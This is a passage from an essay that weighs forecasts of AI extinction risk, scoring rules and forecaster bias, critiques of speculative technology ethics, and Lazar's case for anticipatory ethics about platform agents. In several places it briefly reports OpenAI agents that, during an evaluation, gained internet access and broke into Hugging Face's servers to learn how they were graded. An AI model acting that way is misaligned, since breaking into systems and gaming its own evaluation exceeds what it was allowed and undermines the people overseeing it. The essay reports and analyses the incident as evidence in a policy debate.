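| Average gap per forecast | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Forecasts needed, different events | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Forecasts needed, same events | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Of these, events with a true probability below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

So roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule, and about 99,000 of them contribute nothing. An organizer could drop those and ask only the 1,000 or so questions about rare events. That would work because G, giving 1% to each of 1,000 events, would expect about ten to happen, but on average only five will.

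Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer forecasts. In another of the essay's examples, forecaster A puts the probability of AI extinction at 1%, and forecaster B puts it at 1 in a million. If A habitually gave 1% to events with a true probability of 1 in a million, about 300 such forecasts would reveal the error, because 300 events with a true probability of 1% would all fail to happen only 5% of the time. Distinguishing 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million would take hundreds of thousands of events, but few policies depend on that distinction.

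The claim that nobody can detect exaggerated tail risks is therefore wrong in general, but it holds for AI extinction because there is no set of 1,000 comparable events, or even 300, to score. A forecaster who did well on 1,000 unlikely events from banking, epidemics and coups would have shown an ability to tell 1% from 0.1% in those fields, but whether that ability extended to superintelligent AI would remain a matter of opinion. The argument from scoring thus depends on the argument that AI extinction has no reference class, and adds little to it. It does imply that a record of a few hundred questions about elections and wars, few of them with a true probability below 1%, cannot show whether a forecaster inflates small risks.

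One partial remedy is to score forecasts of smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast harms from AI at several levels of severity, including 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages. Harford suggests that such observable losses may be informative about larger ones. Scientists treat asteroids this way, and the approach would work for AI if small and large disasters had the same causes. But chatbot fraud probably has little in common with a superintelligence takeover. Cases in which AI agents escape their operators' control seem more relevant, although nobody has established how their frequency falls as their severity rises.

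### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are inflated, and the first reason they give is selection bias. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and if it is that powerful, it might well change the world for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction, so people with a high P(doom) may be more likely to take up forecasting. If election forecasters all favored incumbents, they would discover their bias after a few elections, but little evidence arrives that could correct a shared belief about AI extinction. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

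Selection explains how a community could be wrong, but it doesn't show that the community is wrong. Most volcanologists presumably found volcanoes impressive before they studied them, and that doesn't discredit their conclusions. Selection does make a survey of AI researchers weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

titotal adds a bias that affects people with no stake in the matter. Asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, an imaginary friend named Ed says that he knows little about volcanoes, that 99% confidence would be arrogant, and that he'll therefore say 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700. Alexander's rule of giving 50% to anything about which one is totally uncertain is a more extreme case of the same mistake.

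Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic scoring rule leads a rational forecaster with a range of estimates in mind to report the higher end. A forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Milder underestimates are also penalized more than the reverse error. Saying 0.01% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.036 to the expected penalty, whereas saying 1% when it is 0.01% adds 0.0095, about a quarter as much.

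The apparent inflation in these forecasts is mostly an ordinary result of uncertainty. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of their range, weighted by how likely they think each value is. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is as high as 10%, should report about 1%. That is a hundred times the median of the range, and a footnote to the essay suggests that the median may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. But the average is the right figure for deciding how much protection to buy, because those beliefs together imply about a 1% chance of disaster. The Brier score also leads to a report of about 1%, even though it penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally.

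Because results would take a long time to arrive, the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that later forecasters will anchor on the published medians, so that estimates converge without becoming more accurate. titotal describes the same process in a community where a respected thinker says 5%, others defer, and 5% becomes the moderate position. Had the thinker said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead. Anchoring can therefore keep an estimate too low as easily as too high.

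Other biases push estimates down. titotal mentions normalcy bias, the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present, and the ostrich effect, in which people avoid distressing information. Breaking a forecast into steps can also make it too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assigning him a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5⁶ is 1.6%). Trump won the nomination. According to titotal, Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who gets through one stage is more likely to get through the next. A forecast that multiplies the probabilities of many conditions for an AI catastrophe could be too low for the same reason.

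Recent experience with forecasts of AI capabilities also supports this case. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites top forecasters who, in the summer of 2026, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

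Anyone who based a low estimate for 2050 on slow progress now has a reason to raise it, although someone could underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate its threat. The 2024 essay advises anyone who puts any stock in extinction estimates to prefer those of the forecasting experts to those of the AI experts. But the forecasting experts did worse at predicting the speed of AI progress, which is one of the main inputs to such an estimate.

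Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates, but they find them less persuasive and set them aside. They say high estimates need closer scrutiny because people use them to argue for restrictions. This is an argument about the burden of proof, and it gives a government no grounds to believe that the true risk is low.

### What an unreliable number can still do

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when she replied to the essay, defends the numbers on other grounds. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid probabilities fall back on words such as "unlikely" or "negligible". Listeners interpret these words very differently, whereas numbers let two people see whether they disagree.

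An anecdote in the 2024 essay supports her position better than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They take this as proof that people attach very different meanings to the same number, and add that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. But without the number, nobody would have known that Khan and other self-described optimists meant different things by the term.

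Stating beliefs as numbers can also reveal that one person's beliefs are inconsistent, as one of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows. A skeptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The worried person had given such an attack an 80% chance and raises their extinction estimate only to 10.2%. The skeptic had given it a 1% chance and raises theirs to 1 in 1,000. But a 1% chance of the attack, followed by a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction, alone implies a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the skeptic's original estimate. If the skeptic had instead said "very unlikely" before the attack and "unlikely, but more worrying" afterwards, the same contradiction could have gone unnoticed.

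Hickman's other argument is that forecasts create accountability, because readers can check afterwards who was right. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters collectively gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They reached 70% on February 11, 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while news outlets were still publishing confident articles to the contrary. The example supports forecasting in general, but wars have many precedents and this question resolved within months. Nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast of human extinction, so accountability for AI forecasts has to come from questions that resolve sooner. Hickman would trust people less if the answers to those questions consistently surprised them.

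Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind, provided the questions measure something important. In 2024, Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The two agreed with the forecast but thought it told policymakers very little, because the fine print defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Hickman says that the exact distribution of P(doom) figures matters less than finding the events that would come before a catastrophe. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the essay's title suggests. Hickman wants to use the extinction probability to aid discussion, and nothing in her reply shows that it is accurate enough to calculate expected deaths by multiplying it by eight billion.

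### Low estimates need support too

Some people multiply the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows whether the reduction would be 0.1 percentage points or a ten-thousandth of that, which would save about 800 lives. Gowers admits to being very uncertain, and he is discussing mathematicians' own choice to change fields, which restricts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the same calculation would justify almost anything. Even a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to require halting AI development.

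The calculation also requires an estimate of the policy's effect, which P(doom) does not provide. Scientists can estimate the asteroid risk assuming nobody tries to deflect one, then estimate how much a deflection program would help. AI risk has no comparable baseline, because people create the hazard, and a company that wants to sell its product already has some reason to make it follow instructions. People who give a figure of 10% usually don't say how much precaution they are assuming.

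The obvious objection is that this uncertainty counts equally against people who are not worried, because if nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. Yet the 2024 essay states that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, though it gives no number, and Hickman reasonably asks how much the risk would rise. The essay mainly recommends that governments choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but a cautious government would also want to know how those policies would turn out if the risk were high.

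*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, partly answers this objection. They still hold that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", but they now say that the effects of policy are also uncertain, in direction as well as size. They add that governments can reduce uncertainty by funding research on risks and by monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. They also identify policies that should help under any view of AI's future.

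Even so, they advise governments to go ahead cautiously with some measures outside that group, including support for openly released models, while conceding that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This advice makes sense only to someone who thinks that an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely or that restrictions would do little to stop one. No reference class or theory supports either belief. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster change, disputes the idea that "speculative" risks form a category that governments can give lower priority.

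Events in 2026 changed Narayanan and Kapoor's views further. In July, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that their framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. During the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet while the company was evaluating them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how they were being graded. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. In November, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organization that will, among other things, test for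 signs of self-improvement. They explained in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they want early warnings.

Kapoor and Narayanan have not adopted a P(doom). On cyberattacks, they write that "we cannot yet be certain" whether AI will favor attackers, but that the evidence already warrants urgent action. They base this on observed incidents and on an account of why agents can carry out attacks without human help. They don't require a reliable probability before governments act, but they do want evidence of the danger in some milder form first. They believe such evidence will usually appear, and point out that the rogue agents became public knowledge while still bad at covering their tracks and far from able to do serious harm. To expect the same of more capable systems is to make another forecast about AI with very few past cases behind it.

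## The case against ethics built on imagined futures

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to act on a danger only after it has appeared in some milder form. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann asked ethicists for similar restraint almost twenty years earlier, when the fashionable subject was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic and molecular scale. In *If and Then* (2007), he complained that his colleagues were debating immortality and mind-reading machines as though both were about to arrive. His examples also included machines that act on their own, so later events offer a test of his critique.

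### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann objected to arguments that start from a technology that might be possible and end with a demand on people now, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present". His clearest example concerns aging. It is fair to say that if people could ever stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. But this conditional claim tends to be shortened to the claim that anyone who doubts today's research on immortality is complicit in murder. The shorter claim assumes, without any new evidence, that the research will work, and soon.

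One of Nordmann's three charges against this way of arguing was credulity. A British newspaper article had predicted that within 30 years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. It said this was not far-fetched because it was the most conservative of the scenarios under debate. Nordmann observed that this assessment did not draw on cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

Nordmann also thought ethicists were wasting their limited time on machines that read thoughts while surgeons were already implanting electrodes that change patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch.

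Nordmann also argued that some of the questions are unintelligible. People can wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould because they know what learning the piano involves, but nobody can say what would make humanity as a whole better. He wondered whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start beating one another up. He thought debates about human enhancement avoid this problem by treating a person as a technical system whose traits engineers can improve one at a time. His argument has some force against descriptions of how splendid life will be after superintelligence, but little against warnings of extinction, because people can condemn extinction by the values they already hold.

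Nordmann attributed much of the credulity to confusing physical possibility with technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. A shell of solar collectors around the sun may be physically possible, but a government can't use that to predict its energy supply in 2050.

Nordmann accused Nick Bostrom of a related mistake, treating an uncertain outcome as if it were as likely as not. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the alternative. But his conclusion requires only that the chance of human-level AI by then be too large to ignore. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, with its even odds of human-level AI by 2047, suggests that his conclusion has held up well.

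### Trend curves

Nordmann also distrusted extrapolation from past trends. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, held partly because the computer industry used it as a roadmap, and he saw no reason to treat it as a law of all technology. The historian Henry Adams had made that mistake before computers existed. Fisher and Severini recount that he started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

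Nordmann's own example came from a workshop on devices that let paralyzed people spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the workshop's draft minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 at "a similar rate of progress".

Those two measurements fit very different forecasts. If the speed kept rising by the same amount each year, it would reach 40 + 14 × 9.5 = 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. If it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would reach 40 × 20^3.5, or about 1.4 million bits a minute. That is roughly 180,000 letters a minute, more than 200 times as fast as people talk. The data favor neither curve, and the workshop's forecast lies somewhere between them. Nordmann's deeper objection was that choosing letters by concentrating may not be an early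 stage of transmitting thoughts, in which case there is no trend to extend.

Global warming was his example of a sound extrapolation. People first checked that the trend was real, without assuming any new inventions, and then looked for ways to stop it. Measurements also show that AI needs less computation over time, but extending that trend assumes new inventions.

### A plea for less speculation

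Two years later Nordmann repeated the charge of waste in *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009), written with Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that work on the ethics of nanotechnology lagged behind the science. By 2009 the field had its own journal and more than 100 papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip argued that most of this work was too futuristic. They did not count how many of the papers were speculative, so their case rests on examples.

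Ethicists were discussing the privacy of thoughts, even though the performance of brain implants is hard to predict because the brain adapts to them, and linguistics and cognitive psychology were progressing much more slowly than sensors. Few of them had written about remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. Some editors in the field had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the other problems ethicists could be writing about instead.

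They asked ethicists to check whether predictions were plausible before discussing them, and to stop treating nanotechnology as one thing, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different questions. The same advice suits AI, because a hiring algorithm and an agent with internet access have little in common ethically. They also warned that fear of the most futuristic visions could harm scientists by making people suspicious of all ongoing research.

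### The 2007 examples in 2026

Three of Nordmann's examples have fared very differently. In the first, the futurologist Ian Pearson and others said that if machines came to act more independently, criminal law would have to hold them responsible. In the second, if molecular manufacturing, which assembles products molecule by molecule, arrived within 20 to 50 years, societies would have to reorganize their economies for abundance. In the third, if medicine could extend life indefinitely, objecting to the research would amount to letting people die.

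Only machine agency has become a practical matter. Leach (2026) points out in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that Google and IBM advertise agents that act for their users with little or no oversight. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, an act for which a person could expect to be prosecuted. No factory assembles everyday goods molecule by molecule, and everybody still ages. The manufacturing forecast has not failed, though, because its window runs from 2027 to 2057.

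Nordmann's distinction would not have been enough to tell these cases apart in 2007, because as far as anyone knew, all three developments were physically possible and nobody could yet build any of them. He also proposed checking whether a scenario helps justify research that somebody is already funding. AI passed this test, but life extension might have too, since Nordmann's own example of research worth questioning was biomedical work that treats cells as factories with repairable machinery. The test is useful for finding research that deserves scrutiny now, but it doesn't show which futures will arrive.

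A better test would have been whether partial success already creates the problem. A machine without human-level intelligence can cause a legal dispute just by doing something harmful that its owner did not choose in detail, and disputes become more likely as machines gain independence. By contrast, partial success at molecular manufacturing produces better materials but does not end scarcity, and a drug that adds five years to people's lives does not raise the question of withholding immortality.

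Anyone could have applied this criterion in 2007 without foreseeing language models. It would have shown which problem could arrive gradually, but not when. It deserves suspicion because it was chosen in hindsight to fit three cases, but it also fits a fourth example on Nordmann's list. He noted that any diagnosis of an incurable illness already creates the same predicament as genetic tests for untreatable diseases.

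Picking the right topic would not have been enough either. Pearson proposed holding machines responsible, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, the pressing question was which people or companies should answer for what the agents did. A legal scholar who had spent 2007 designing punishments for robots would have prepared for the wrong question.

One alternative Nordmann described was to wait until a problem appears, as the toxicity of nanoparticles eventually did. For AI agents, that would mean starting the discussion after businesses had come to depend on them, when, according to Collingridge's dilemma, the technology is harder to change.

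### Preparing for the unlikely, and exploring without predicting

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that whether a scenario is speculative is irrelevant. If an outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can favor preparing for it even when it is very unlikely. She thought ethicists should work on whatever does most to protect or create value, and that keeping them away from speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

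Her reply is right as far as it goes, but it needs a third quantity besides likelihood and severity. The expected benefit of early work on a problem is roughly

Benefit = *p* × *L* × *r*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is its size and *r* is the share of it that early work would prevent. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of killing a million people. If a year of ethical work now would prevent a thousandth of the deaths, its expected benefit is ten lives. If it would prevent only a millionth, because nobody yet understands the technology well enough to give useful advice, the benefit is a hundredth of a life, and the ethicist should probably study remote monitoring instead. The robot punishments of 2007 had a small *r* even though their subject turned out to matter. For human extinction *L* is enormous, which can outweigh a small *r*, but then everything depends on a value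 of *p* that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify.

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, answered in 2010 by proposing to replace speculative nanoethics with an "explorative philosophy" of nanotechnology, which examines what visions of the future mean and which questions they raise without predicting that they will come true. Nordmann had allowed for this kind of work. He objected to treating thought experiments as foresight, but he saw nothing wrong with asking people whether they would choose their own body and mind if they were free to pick, just as Descartes could imagine an evil demon without believing in one.

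Nordmann later extended his doubts to "anticipation", the practice of building scenarios to guide research policy, and argued that responsible innovation does not need it. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies that Nordmann defined it too narrowly, as preparedness based on knowledge of what may come. Urueña distinguishes prediction, strategic planning, the exploration of alternatives, and critical anticipation, in which people with different interests argue over whether a proposed future is plausible or desirable. Nordmann's criticisms count heavily against prediction but support critical anticipation, which exposes hidden assumptions. Lazar's technological horizon is a later attempt to keep such work close to what people know.

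Some evidence suggests that exploration can be useful. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compares the harms people named after reading a story, after reading and discussing one, and without a story. Without a story, 79% of answers concerned worse health, loss of services or breaches of privacy. The researchers measured the spread of answers across 17 types of harm with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers become more varied. Entropy was 2.3 bits without a story, 2.9 with one and 3.7 with discussion, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types. Only the discussion group named political and cultural harms. The experiment did not test whether the extra harms were likely, but it supports Grunwald's modest claim, and exploration may help identify outcomes that forecasters leave off their lists.

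### Deep hype and hidden assumptions

Critics of AI forecasts have revived Nordmann's charges, usually adding that somebody profits from the imagined future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which rises quickly and often ends in disappointment, from "deep hype", the promise of a transformed civilization at some undefined later date. Because the date is undefined, nobody can check the promise now, and investors can keep funding it. The vagueness of AGI also helps sustain the promise, because its promoters can change the definition, the date or the expected use, whereas a narrowly defined technology such as insulin either works or fails.

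This explains how belief in AGI could survive without evidence, but it does not show that the evidence is missing. A true promise that is slow to come about looks the same for years as a false one, and investors have reason to fund both. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as lacking technical feasibility, a weaker premise now that AI has repeatedly outpaced forecasts. The concept works better as a warning about particular claims. For example, no one can hold a company to the claim that AGI will "eventually" cure all disease, because it doesn't name a specific task and a year.

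In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden premises in academic work on existential risk. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and analyzed the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria. Almost none discussed the chips, money, data centers or political support a runaway AI would need. Many authors moved from AI to AGI without explanation, and a considerable share tied loss of control to machine consciousness or similar inner states. Numerical estimates were common, such as one author's 5% chance of AGI within a few years. Bareis and colleagues, citing Nordmann, think such figures make guesses seem objective.

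Bareis and colleagues are right to complain about missing conditions. A forecast that AI will escape human control by 2040 has to assume that someone keeps building and powering the machines, and it should state that assumption. But they go further than their evidence when they conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" more than plausible trajectories. An argument that leaves out the supply of chips is incomplete, but chips may still be plentiful. The review's sample was also narrow. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases do not cover all views in the field, and they excluded blogs, books and commentaries, where much of the debate takes place.

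### How AI comes to seem inevitable

Nordmann pointed out that supporters and opponents of human enhancement both assumed the technology was coming. *Culture in the Code* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI, where people who expect extinction and people who expect abundance both accept that AGI will arrive. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic create this impression. Altman describes the history of computing as people learning to "melt sand" and ending up with AI, which makes a long series of decisions by companies and investors look like a natural process.

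Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong belief that technology must transform humanity from a weaker belief that it will probably do so if trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. The strong belief can help bring about the transformation, because a company convinced that someone will build AGI has a reason to build it first.

Belief in inevitability can also narrow the choices lawmakers consider. Leach analyzed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and their stories about AI's effects made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even un-American. Leach compares this with the response to a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed around 1950. The harvester eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, and many people dismissed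 those who objected as enemies of progress. A study of hearings cannot show what the senators would have done without the witnesses' arguments.

The charge of presenting AI's path as predetermined fits some participants better than others. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) applies it to advocates of existential-risk policy. Yet in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with such risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which makes sense only if people can choose to stop. An argument about extinction can be conditional on companies continuing to develop AI, and it then gives people a reason to stop that development.

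### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The charge of waste became a public dispute in 2023. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In Scientific American, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accused corporate laboratories of steering regulators toward imaginary scenarios. The charge combines claims about what worries the public, what governments do and how experts spend their time, and the evidence differs for each.

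The public is the best-studied case. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

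As intended, the existential items raised the perceived capability of AI to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings relative to the control group, with *P* values corrected for the large number of hypotheses.

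| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (*P* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*P* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (*P* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*P* = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (*P* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*P* = 0.67) |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second study points toward distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the third and largest study. In that study, participants in every group also rated immediate harms from AI as more likely than existential ones. The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming articles does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could express more concern about one without giving up concern about another,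 whereas legislators have limited time and must trade attention to one risk against attention to another.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same line, since the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds little support for the charge that concern about existential risk diverts these from present harms. Its evidence includes President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and the California governor's decision to sign bills on deepfakes but veto the one aimed at catastrophic risk. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but these government actions are on the public record.

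Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 analysis of internet searches and grants. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that no hidden cause drives both kinds of search, which is doubtful because all these searches follow the news. The grants are easier to interpret. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. But one grant is not enough to establish what the League would have received without those headlines.

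The evidence is mixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger. The organizers said other bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation, which is reasonable if those bodies did handle them. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

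Nordmann and Rip were concerned about experts' time, and a philosopher who spends a year on superintelligence does not spend it on hiring algorithms. Whether the field as a whole loses depends on whether the subject attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something else entirely. Nanoethics grew from a handful of serious publications to more than a hundred in six years, and Nordmann and Rip thought that grand promises had helped create the demand. Those promises probably drew in some ethicists who would never have written about brain electrodes anyway.

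## The case for ethics within a technological horizon

Nordmann complained that ethicists start from a possibility and end up treating it as fact. Seth Lazar, in his 2025 defense of anticipatory ethics, still reasons from possibilities but limits which ones ethicists should use. Anticipatory ethics tries to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design. Lazar admits that much of it has been poor. He says some writers on extinction claim to know that a superintelligent AI would end human life without knowing anything about the world it would enter. Earlier writers saw that the internet could trap people in echo chambers and concluded that it would. Both groups inferred a social outcome from the technology alone.

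### When looking ahead is worth the effort

Lazar thinks anticipatory ethics is most useful under four conditions:

1. The technology is progressing fast.
2. The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be short.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have levers with which to influence those outcomes in advance.

AI clearly met the first condition by 2025. Three years earlier, a program could beat anyone at chess but fail if the board changed slightly. It was also plausible then that language models could only improve so far, because they used the same amount of computation on every fragment of text and could not undo a bad start. Reasoning models eased both limits because they can work longer on hard problems and retrace their steps.

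The second condition is more contentious, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to become products slowly. Lazar replies that Google's original search method took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, whereas by 2010 research on predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months of a conference. A more recent example is OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can browse, send email and make purchases for their users. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for people paying $100 a month, then opened them to $20 subscribers and to Europe in early December. The main obstacle was the cost of computation. By OpenAI's own measure, its new GPT-6.2 Sol model does the harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs. This example shows how quickly a company can offer a product,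 but not how quickly people will change the way they live to use it.

On the third condition, Lazar thinks even fairly ordinary AI could raise the rate of economic growth tenfold, or give attackers such an advantage that no networked computer is secure. The fourth condition distinguishes AI from cloning or medicine. An ethicist can advise a government to permit or forbid a treatment but cannot adjust its side effects, whereas developers can adjust how an agent behaves before they release it.

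Lazar's evidence that such work succeeds is weaker. He credits researchers who warned about biased algorithms with keeping the harm smaller than their own literature had suggested. That may be true, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Some of his cases, such as Google's photo classifier and facial recognition, were also already in use when people discovered their biases, so they are better evidence for early correction than for foresight.

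### The horizon and the method

Lazar considers only AI systems that are plausible extensions of existing ones, and assumes that political, economic and social institutions stay roughly as they are. These restrictions are meant to keep the discussion within the technological horizon of what people can reasonably understand.

Relaxing either restriction multiplies the futures an ethicist has to examine. Four levels of agent ability under present institutions make four futures, but combining them with ten possible political and economic orders makes forty. Lazar also argues, on practical grounds, that researchers can test and modify systems like the ones they already have, but can influence a purely hypothetical system only by stopping AI research altogether.

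Inside the horizon, the method has five steps:

1. Give up predicting how everything will turn out.
2. Assume a capability that could plausibly grow out of existing systems.
3. Describe the laws, markets and habits that the technology would enter.
4. Find the features that would make particular harms or benefits more likely in that setting.
5. Look for points where developers, companies or governments could intervene.

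The fourth step produces a comparison, which can be written as

P(*H* | *C*, *E*, *F*) > P(*H* | *C*, *E*, not *F*)

where *H* is the harm, *C* the assumed capability, *E* the environment and *F* the feature. For example, an ethicist might judge that capable agents have a 60% chance of concentrating power if large platforms control them and a 30% chance if users do. This comparison could be correct even if capable agents had only a 5% chance of arriving. It also identifies a point of intervention, because someone can change who controls the agents.

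### The argument about platform agents

Lazar developed his main example with Kolt and Sayash Kapoor, who rejects putting probabilities on extinction. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) consider language-model agents that handle most of what people do online. These agents would enter an economy in which Google mediates search, Amazon mediates shopping and Meta mediates much of social life. An intermediary can represent one side, as a lawyer should, or stand between two sides and take a cut of their dealings, as platforms do. A "platform agent" works for the platform company that controls it, even when it is carrying out a user's tasks.

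The argument that such agents would concentrate power relies on several mechanisms. Targeted advertising has little effect on most individuals and works mainly because platforms apply it to billions of people. An agent that has read someone's mail and remembers years of conversation could tailor its influence to that person. A traveler can now arrange a second stay directly with an Airbnb host, and a careful shopper can look elsewhere for a better product. People who leave these tasks to an agent lose these ways of bypassing a platform, and the company that owns the agent could favor its own goods or sellers who pay. Switching agents would also be harder than switching websites, because the new agent would have to learn the user's habits. A company could also enforce its rules in advance by building agents that refuse to do what it dislikes.

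Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates" that act only for their users and run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They call for public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own, open standards that let agents work across services, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) also argues for agents that users own, and warns that "a more capable model is not a more benevolent model".

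### Dots, Muse and the first months of consumer agents

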